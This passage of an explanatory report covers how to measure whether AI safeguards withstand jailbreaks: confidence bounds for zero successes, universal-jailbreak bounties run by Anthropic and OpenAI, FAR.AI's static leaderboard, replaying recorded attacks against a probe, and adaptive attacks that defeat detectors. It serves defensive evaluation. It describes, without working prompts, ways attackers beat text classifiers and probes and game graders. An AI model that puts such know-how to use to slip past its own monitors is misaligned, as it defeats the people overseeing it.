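Testers can run the same attack on accounts exempt from bans and on ordinary accounts, and report both results. For each type of account, they measure how often the attack beats the detectors at each number of queries. On ordinary accounts, they also record the number of flags before each ban, how long each ban took, how many accounts the attack used and whether the testers could open new ones. If the attack succeeds far more often on exempt accounts, the protection comes mostly from enforcement.

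An easier method is to log the order of flags on exempt accounts and check how far the attack had got by the twentieth flag. This gives only a rough estimate of performance under bans, because an attacker who expected a ban would search more cautiously, perhaps working offline more, and might get further before reaching the limit.

### How to read zero successes

A test that finds no joint bypass still leaves room for a success rate above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is roughly

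p ≈ 3/n

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, which is the upper 95% confidence bound given by the rule of three. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 more attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same reasoning applies to false positives. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, a text classifier built on GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of 3,217 benign coding sessions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.09% on the false positive rate, while the researchers give 0.12%, using a slightly more cautious method. They also estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the sessions. This gave a standard error of zero because resampling sessions with no flags can never produce a flag, and they point out that it does not mean the risk of false positives is zero.

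The rule fails when attempts are not independent. If the 300 attempts were ten small variations on each of 30 ideas, and the variations on each idea tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be closer to 30 attempts and the bound closer to 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed had no successes in 300 attempts on Llama-2, but they searched each of 100 requests three times, which raises the same problem. Counting each request as one independent attempt gives a bound of 3% instead of 1%.

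The rule of three fails more seriously when the attacker learns, because the chance of success then changes during the test. Boundary Point Jailbreaking improves gradually, and the harmful question itself may stay blocked until late in the run. If a tester stopped such a run after 300,000 queries with no success, the rule would put the success rate below 0.001%, yet finishing the run might produce a string that works on most questions.

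For an adaptive attack, it makes sense to count complete searches. If 30 separate searches all fail, each starting afresh with the same budget, then by the rule up to about 10% of such searches might still succeed. This bound applies only to that search method, that budget and goals like those in the test. An attacker with a better method could succeed more often, as the 30-point gap between PAIR and the agentic attacker shows.

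### Dividing a fixed budget

A tester with a limited number of queries has to decide how many to use on each detector alone and how many on the pair. The split below is an invented example that assumes 100 harmful goals, 40,000 queries and accounts exempt from bans.

| What the search attacks | First round, queries per goal | Second round, queries per goal | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
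| Model with the probe only | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Model with the text classifier only | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Model with both, under the production rule | 50 | 200 | 25,000 |

The first round gives every version of the system the same budget, so the tester can compare the four curves directly. The second round tests only the pair, extending its curve to 250 queries per goal to show whether attack success is still rising.

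The tester can also use the first round's results to plan the second. If the search often beats the text classifier but almost never beats the probe, the tester could use most of the second round to try to lower the probe's score. For a cascade, the tester could use half of the second round for attacks that avoid escalation and half for attacks that allow it and try to beat the combined score. The tester should also split each round between at least two search methods.

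The second round may start from attempts that beat one detector in the first. The query count for any resulting joint bypass then includes those from the earlier search, and the tester should report these results separately from those of searches that attacked both detectors from the start. If neither round finds a joint bypass, the upper bound on joint bypasses is about 3% of similar goals, for these search methods at this budget. This bound is based on the 100 goals, not the 25,000 queries.

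## What universal-jailbreak bounties measure

In a bounty, the developer sets a challenge, gives people access to the guarded model and pays whoever succeeds. The attackers decide how to divide their effort between the detectors. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for universal jailbreaks, each with a fixed list of harmful questions to answer. Anthropic's main published evidence on how well its probe and text classifier together withstand human attackers comes from such a programme.

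### The rules of a bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. However, Anthropic says it was already rewarding invited researchers for finding flaws in its released models.

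Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the programme, choosing them for experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Anthropic described the system's architecture to participants and gave them ten target questions about CBRN weapons. An answer passed if it earned at least half the rubric score of an average answer from a model without safeguards, and the payment rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the programme, participants could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

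The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

That result depends heavily on the rules. If the rules had required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report would have passed on more than five questions. The choice of questions also mattered, since only four reports contained an answer to the hardest one and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. The bounty also tested a system that Anthropic could not have released, because its classifiers were set strictly enough to refuse about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

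Participants also exploited the grading. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly relied on rewording questions into more innocent ones, or on very long answers that collected rubric points through volume. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. A bounty pays for whatever the grader accepts, so some successful submissions may not be joint bypasses.

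Willison (2025) objected to the goal, arguing that an attack that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The figures for individual questions support this. The bounty recorded no universal jailbreak, but each of the ten questions had at least four passing reports.

The usual argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks is that building a weapon takes many steps. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting help on each of ten steps has about a 0.6% chance of getting help on all ten. But attackers can combine methods, so Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports. At the stricter standard, no participant got answers to more than six questions. A group that shared its attacks could do better than any one member, so a developer should publish results for each question as well as the number of universal jailbreaks.

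### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the challenge to anyone. Participants had a week to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The model was guarded by an input classifier and an output classifier but no probe. Anthropic counts 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count probably leaves out anyone who didn't pass it.

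Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, which required feeding in parts of the answer and making changes for some questions. It decided that the other two did not meet its definition. Two days into the challenge, Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every question and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 in all, including awards to the two who won neither prize.

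Four people passed every question that week, but Anthropic accepted only one attack as universal, so the number of successes depends on which is counted. The automated grader made few mistakes by comparison. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26%.

Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a novice building a weapon could find out only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live product it could have updated them and investigated the accounts that kept triggering them.

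Later programmes went back to invited participants. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. The top reward has since risen to $35,000.

### OpenAI's rounds

OpenAI has kept its bounties to biological and chemical risks. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that answered all ten of its questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had the same number of questions and the same prizes, but added that the prompt must not trigger moderation, so an answer would not count if a detector flagged it.

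The third round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), cut the number of questions from ten to five and covered only GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app. It no longer listed a set prize for using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000.

| Start | Guarded model | Questions | Top reward | Outcome given by the developer |
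|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak; $95,000 paid |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Claude Opus 4 | Not in the announcement | $25,000 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | None in the programme announcements |
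| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | None in the programme announcements |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 5 | $25,000 | None in the programme announcements |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (GPT-5.5 until July 27) | Not in the announcement | $50,000 | None in the programme announcements |

In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI did not report how many people took part in the earlier rounds, how many queries they sent or whether anyone won. It doubled the reward, which is equally consistent with nobody having won and with somebody having won too easily. The bounties therefore provide no usable measure of how well OpenAI's combination of activation and text classifiers resists attack.

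Even if OpenAI published the number of winners, the rounds would be hard to compare. Suppose a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question. It would work on all five of five questions 33% of the time, and on all ten of ten questions 11% of the time. The April 2026 challenge had fewer questions, so it may have been easier for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

### Four campaigns, with and without the probe

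Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty campaign on each of four Anthropic systems, always with eight CBRN questions. Their main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it gets at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

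| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
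| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the system with the probe as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability.

The intervals treat each count as Poisson, which is the standard model for rare events that happen independently at a steady rate. If μ is the number of vulnerabilities one would expect in a campaign, the chance of finding exactly k is

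P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

For a count of one, the 95% interval for μ runs from 0.025 to 5.57. If μ were 0.025, a campaign would find one or more only 2.5% of the time, and if μ were 5.57, it would find one or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 198 gives the rates per thousand queries in the last row. The true rate could be anywhere from a small fraction of the cascade's measured rate to about three times that rate.

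Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The oldest system and the one with the probe had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the probe's campaign received 22% of their combined queries. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of turning up in the probe's campaign. The chance that at most one of the 14 would do so is

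0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

If the two systems were equally robust, a gap at least this favourable to the probe would occur about 15% of the time (one-sided p ≈ 0.15), so the counts alone do not establish that the newer system is better. The same calculation against the cascade of two text classifiers gives p = 0.51, which is no evidence of a difference.

The probe's campaign was too short to be conclusive. If participants had found no vulnerabilities in the 198,000 queries, the comparison with the oldest system would have given a p-value of about 0.04. If they had made twice as many queries and found vulnerabilities at the same rate as they actually did, the p-value would have been about 0.05.

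The evidence that the three newer designs as a group improved on the oldest one is somewhat better. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. But this grouping was chosen after the counts were known, and all three designs read the response together with the prompt, so any improvement may have come from the exchange classifiers and not the probe. The tests with recorded attacks provide stronger evidence of the probe's contribution.

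The intervals from all these calculations are probably too narrow, because bounty queries cluster around a few participants and ideas, which makes counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts.

### What else changed between campaigns

The tests also differed because the systems guarded three different models, which may differ in how readily they refuse and how well they answer once jailbroken. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. That is plausible, but the last system uses a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, so its detector changed along with the model.

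Before the third campaign, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. In the 2024 bounty, some questions were more than seven times as likely as others to appear in a successful report, so the new questions could easily have shifted the results by more than the differences between systems. The last two campaigns are the fairest pair to compare because both used the revised protocol, but their counts do not distinguish the two systems.

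At the same time, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. This gave someone whose attack worked on six questions more reason to keep improving it before reporting it. Six questions are enough for an attack to count as a high-risk vulnerability, so the new rewards could have lowered the number of high-risk vulnerabilities reported even if the safeguards had stayed the same.

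Queries used API credits in the earlier campaigns but were free in the later ones. Free queries encourage people to try more variations of each idea, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. But Anthropic also began giving participants practice questions with their rubrics, which should have improved their attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for something else. This is sensible, but it makes the total depend on how strict the detectors are, because a cautious participant might pass the 5% threshold on a strict system but not on a lenient one.

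Time is also hard to compare. Participants averaged about 114 queries an hour, or nearly two a minute, over the 1,736 hours spent on the system with the probe. Some probably used scripts, just as some participants in the 2024 bounty used other language models, so "human red-teaming" can include prompts that nobody typed.

The finder of the one vulnerability found in the probe system estimated that it took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But a single vulnerability is automatically the fastest, while the fastest of five will usually be well below their average. The five found in the cascade took 33 hours on average, so by average time the cascade looks slightly harder to break.

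### What the bounty missed

No participant found an attack that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions at the required level. For the cascade, that result was misleading, because the experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it. The cascade, which had no probe, had withstood 569,000 bounty queries, nearly three times as many as the system with a probe.

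The lack of universal jailbreaks against the probe system is even weaker evidence. Participants had found four against the oldest system, and at that rate 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average. Even if the probe system were no better, a campaign of that length would find none about 32% of the time. The campaign was also small compared with automated attacks. Davies and colleagues used more than three times as many queries in one run against Anthropic's text classifiers.

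Participants in the last campaign may have known about the probe. Cunningham and colleagues do not say so, but they largely followed the protocol of the 2024 bounty, in which Anthropic described the architecture.

Cunningham and colleagues also do not report how the one successful attack worked, so it is unclear whether it evaded both detectors or only avoided escalation.

### Why developers still run them

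Despite these weaknesses, bounties bring in methods that the developer's own search may lack, and participants have a reason to keep going after the obvious ones fail. Participants also attack everything between the prompt and the answer. A test of the classifiers alone would not have revealed the software fault that released text after a flag in the 2024 programme. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that developers need regular human red-teaming alongside synthetic tests, because a team that relies on the same test cases may fit its safeguards to them.

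A success is also easy to interpret. When someone in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic learned that an outsider could beat the system within a week. A bounty that yields little is harder to interpret, because the result depends on who took part and how hard they tried.

The participants may not resemble real attackers. Invited programmes leave out people without a track record, and some skilled people refuse the terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, quote one who was interested in OpenAI's bounty but thought a non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask". *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests a trial environment where people without credentials could show what they can do. Vetting avoids inviting strangers to practise getting weapons information, and it may also produce a stronger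 group than the novices the safeguards are mainly meant to stop. But a determined attacker could have more skill and much more time than either group.

Pay also affects who takes part. Dividing total payments by estimated hours gives about $20 an hour for the 2024 bounty and $15 for the public challenge. Most participants earned far less, because a few winners took most of the money. OpenAI promised its full prize only to the first winner in its first three rounds, which makes a long search even riskier.

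OpenAI's $50,000 prize is also less than a third of the $172,000 it now pays for exceptional findings in its ordinary security bounty (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Nobody knows what a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would fetch on a black market, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that researchers may sell jailbreaks if they have no well-paid way to report them. Higher prizes would probably attract more effort. Outside contests also offer money, including one with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Even with a larger prize, the developer would need to publish the number of hours and queries to show how much effort went into a search that failed.

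### Secrecy and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to the restrictions on disclosure. Anthropic forbids participants in its CBRN bounty from revealing jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Neither programme makes clear whether someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies.

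Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working attack before the developer fixes it could help someone build a weapon. They propose that participants keep prompts and harmful answers secret but be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they want an independent body to receive reports, grade them and publish totals, as a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software flaws since 1988.

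Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so both have relevant experience but also a stake in the rules. Anthropic's conduct supports their view that less secrecy is possible. In 2026 it opened an unpaid channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 without an NDA, and researchers may publish after agreeing on the timing. It also published the counts for all four classifier campaigns without revealing any working attack, so confidentiality doesn't explain why OpenAI has not released similar totals.

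Developers also grade the attacks on their own products, and a universal jailbreak would embarrass them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers cannot see the rubrics used to grade their submissions. This is only partly true of Anthropic's later campaigns, which gave participants the rubrics for the retired questions. Participants still had no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic's rulings on the four people who passed every question in its public challenge show how much can depend on the company's judgement.

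A published scale would at least let outsiders check such rulings. Anthropic released a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks alongside the Fable 5 channel. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. Such a scale would give a partial jailbreak some credit, whereas most bounties record only that it was not universal. The CBRN bounties have no equivalent yet.

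### Whether anyone attacked both detectors

The most serious limitation of using a bounty to test a probe and a text classifier together is that it pays for results and lets participants choose the method. They look for the easiest way to succeed, which in 2024 often meant exploiting the grading rubric. The people behind the 198,000 queries against Anthropic's production system may all have been trying to disguise text rather than lower the probe's score. If so, the bounty tested the pair only against attacks on text classifiers.

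Until attackers learn more about the system, a developer can reasonably care only about whether it holds, and not which part stopped an attack, because bounty participants arguably behave as real attackers do. But attackers can now read about the probe in Anthropic's paper.

The developer can find out much of this from its own logs. With both detectors' scores for every query, it could publish how many attempts each would have caught alone and how many would have got past both. It could also offer a separate prize for an attack that gets a harmful answer without triggering escalation, which would give participants a reason to try to evade the probe.

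Testing different configurations gives information that even good logs would not contain. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation versions of the same model with and without its biological classifiers. With full safeguards, the model refused every request in a test about evading the screening of orders for genetic material. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. Bounty participants using the fully guarded model would have seen only refusals on that task and could not have known how rarely the early version refused without the classifiers.

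## Comparing adaptive results with static benchmarks

A bounty takes days or weeks and usually tests one system. A static benchmark lets a tester quickly run the same attacks against many systems, which makes it easier to compare companies' safeguards. But the attacks do not adapt to each system, which limits what testers can learn from the scores.

The attack success rate on a static benchmark is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. Anyone who has the benchmark's attacks can do about as well, and someone who revises them may do much better. A high rate is therefore good evidence that a system is weak, but a low rate shows only that those particular attacks rarely work.

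### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues prepared FAR.AI's leaderboard, a large static benchmark, in July 2026. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, into 1,500 attack variants. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked the other 500. The variants targeted 360 harmful goals, split evenly among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

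Running every variant on every goal against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages. They first tried each variant on eight goals per domain. Variants that worked on at least four moved on to 24 new goals, and those that worked on at least half of these moved on to all 72 goals in the domain. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of those 72. The screening probably discarded few good attacks, since a variant that works on 75% of goals would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

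| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are easy to interpret because fixed attacks built mostly from public techniques beat both models, so a real attacker could too. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, is based on the same reasoning. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails is behind the state of the art, because other developers already run defences that stop these attacks.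 A model that passes may still be insecure. They recommend defences including activation monitors and separate filters on inputs and outputs.

Fixed attacks are also useful for tracking a product over time. Ten of the expert variants were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

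The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. The benchmark cannot rank the two models or show whether the model's own refusals, a probe or a text classifier stopped each attack. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that revises an attack in response to the target, because running these searches across all their variants and goals would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can work especially well against the most robust systems, where static attacks tend to stop improving. One omitted method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, beat the text classifiers guarding an older Claude model.

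### Where the $14,200 figure comes from

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), leads with the cost of breaking each model, which it gives as less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for the other two. These figures come from two different calculations.

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is therefore an average over 63 jailbreaks, some of which may be closely related. The 63 include any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and no variant was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The technical results therefore do not support the launch post's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information "across every domain we tested".

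The other calculation estimates what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak should expect to spend:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × duplication factor

The attacker screens each variant on eight goals, then confirms the promising ones with about 100 attempts to be fairly sure they clear the 75% threshold. The duplication factor raises the cost when the successful variants are near copies of one another, because there are then fewer distinct ideas for the attacker to find. This method gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where it failed, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks, it gives $206, whereas the launch post reports $24, the average spent per jailbreak found.

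If no variant works, the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three. If 1,000 random variants all fail, the share of variants that work could still be as high as 0.3%, or about one in 333. They therefore use the cost of trying 333 variants as the lower bound.

That cost depends heavily on how many attempts each variant needs. At a hypothetical 10 cents per attempt, trying 333 variants would cost about $270 with eight attempts each and $3,400 with 103. Yet Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which they found nothing, whether or not the attacker screens variants first. The figure is therefore better read as a common limit on what this test could detect than as an estimate of how hard either model is to break.

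The $14,200 is also an average, not a minimum. If 0.3% of variants work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the expected cost. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks. The bound applies only to attackers who pick at random from this pool, so it gives no minimum cost for attackers who learn from each failure. The launch post acknowledges the general limitation, calling the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

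### Replaying old attacks against a new probe

A developer can get a quick estimate of a new detector's value by replay, which means running the detector over attacks recorded before it was installed. Alfano and colleagues did this with the probe they built for Reflection AI's model, Beam. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had adapted its attacks to Beam and succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts (8.27%) at 88 harmful cyber tasks.

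The researchers then scored those successes with the probe. It flagged 1,171 before Beam began to answer and 24 during the answer. That left 87 unflagged, or 0.56% of all attempts. If only the flags raised before the answer count, the figure is 0.72%.

The replay is good evidence that the probe catches attacks that Beam's existing safeguards miss, but it doesn't show how the probe would do against an attacker adapting to it. Shade received no feedback from the probe, so its attacks were adaptive against Beam's safeguards but static against the probe. If the probe had been running, Shade would have received feedback about 1,195 more failures and could have changed its approach.

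The improvement also looks smaller when measured by task. Before the probe was added, Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 tasks. The probe missed at least one successful attack on 16 of them, so success fell by 93% per attempt but by 79% per task. An attacker who knew which recorded attacks still worked could reuse them, so an adaptive attacker could succeed on at least these 16 tasks.

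Part of the result may come from the probe having trained on similar attacks, because Gray Swan also supplied traces for its training data. The result also depends on the threshold, which Alfano and colleagues set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign sessions. At that setting the probe flagged only 0.56% of real coding sessions (the match with the attack figure is a coincidence), but 19.3% of the benign test sessions from Gray Swan. The 19.3% estimate has a standard error of nearly nine points, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

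Alfano and colleagues also replayed the attacks against three text classifiers, one at a time, but never against the probe and a text classifier together. Counting how many of the 87 attacks that got past the probe were caught by a text classifier would require no new attacks. A fair comparison between the combination and the probe alone would also require both to have the same false-positive rate.

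Replaying recorded attacks is most useful as a first check. If the probe and classifier together miss many of them, the developer has something to fix and does not yet need a resource-intensive search. If they miss none, the developer still has to run the adaptive test.

### How large the gap can be

The best-known measurements of the gap between static and adaptive results come from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 defences. One defence trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, while an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded 96% of the time. For two other defences, which change how the prompt is presented to the model, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with static attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones.

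Four of the defences were text detectors for prompt injection. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its decision, which is more than an outsider would normally get.

Another defence depends on a hidden check. A search designed without knowledge of the check succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its attacks happened to pass the check. Success rose to 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. Secrecy helped a little in this case, but the defence was weak even with the check hidden.

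Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of scenarios, the static attack succeeded in none, the automated search in 69%, and the participants as a group in all. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people searching in different ways had many more chances than one program.

These results don't let anyone calculate an adaptive score from a static one, because defences with near-zero static results had very different adaptive results. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used, and they warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They also write that their attacks got past combinations of guardrails, but they give no success rates for the combinations. None of the detectors they tested was an activation probe.

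Most of these defences were research defences and small detectors. Commercial systems probably hold up better, but the difference may appear as more effort for the attacker instead of a low success rate. The successful attack on Anthropic's text classifiers needed 660,000 queries, far more than most static benchmarks use. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken. Developers also need to know how much effort breaking it would take.

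### What has to stay the same

To measure the gap between static and adaptive results for a probe and a text classifier, the tester should change only the attacker. Both tests need the same goals, guarded model, combination rule, false-positive rate, judge, definition of success and number of attempts per goal. A change in any of these can produce a gap even if adaptation makes no difference.

The choice of goals alone can make static and adaptive results differ. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak for biology but many for cyberattacks, so a static test on biology and an adaptive test on cyberattacks would give very different results. The guarded model also affects the results because it refuses some requests itself and produces the activations that the probe uses.

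A detector's false-positive rate can change with the traffic even when its threshold stays fixed. Alfano and colleagues chose each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of one set of benign sessions, then tested the detectors on single cybersecurity requests. Their probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests, and a text classifier built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 57.6%. But the probe also flagged 2.00% of the benign requests, compared with 0.13% for the text classifier, so comparing only the catch rates favors the probe. All three text classifiers did slightly better than the probe on these requests across false-positive rates below 10%, but the probe did better on long agent sessions.

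The definition of success and the number of attempts are harder to match, because benchmarks report such different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes benchmarks of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, covering 54 models, some newer than the ones FAR.AI tested in July. They give the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 13% of the time against the first model and 44% of the time against the second. An attack that works on 5.7% of attempts is far below FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, so a model could have no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's results and still have a worrying score in Gray Swan's.

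An adaptive search usually makes many attempts per goal, while a static test may make only one. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of feedback, a tester can add a third test that uses fixed attacks but allows as many attempts per goal as the adaptive search. The difference in results between that test and the adaptive one is what the attacker gains from feedback.

The same judge should grade every test. People should also check the successful attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did, to make sure that none succeeded only by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

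### What a report should state

A reader can set an adaptive result beside a static score only if the report gives enough detail to check those conditions. For a probe and a text classifier tested together, it should include:

- the versions of the model, the probe and the text classifier, with their thresholds and the rule that combines their scores;
- the attacker's access to each detector, what the testers knew about the design, and whether their accounts could be banned;
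- the budget allowed and the amount used, in queries, money and expert hours;
- attack success against the unguarded model, each detector alone and the pair;
- how many harmful, useful answers each detector missed, and how many both missed;
- the share of benign requests refused, both in ordinary traffic and in specialist work such as biology;
- an interval for each main result, based on independent goals or searches and not on the number of queries;
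- the methods that failed, including any that the testers abandoned early;
- what the developer withheld, why, and who has examined it.

Benign refusals belong on the list because a developer can improve any attack score by blocking more requests. All of FAR.AI's 360 goals are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that avoids this problem by scoring models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

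Most of the harm from overblocking can fall on specialists. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, which often refused routine biology tasks yet failed to recognise many concealed threats. The model providers' filters blocked so many requests that the agents could reason about the biology in only a fraction of them. In those that got through, some agents found dangers that the filters had missed. A high block rate therefore doesn't prove that a system detects threats well.

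Failed methods belong on the list because a low success rate is better evidence that a system resists attack when several good searches have produced it. If a developer tries five methods and reports only the weakest, its system looks stronger than it is. A tester who tries fifty methods and describes only the one that worked makes the attack look easier than it was.

### A worked report

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer publishes results for a system that blocks an exchange if either its probe or its text classifier flags it. The attacker knows that the system has both detectors, learns only whether it blocked each query, and uses accounts exempt from bans. The test covers 100 goals, and an attempt succeeds if the system allows it and the answer earns at least half the rubric score of the unguarded model's answer.

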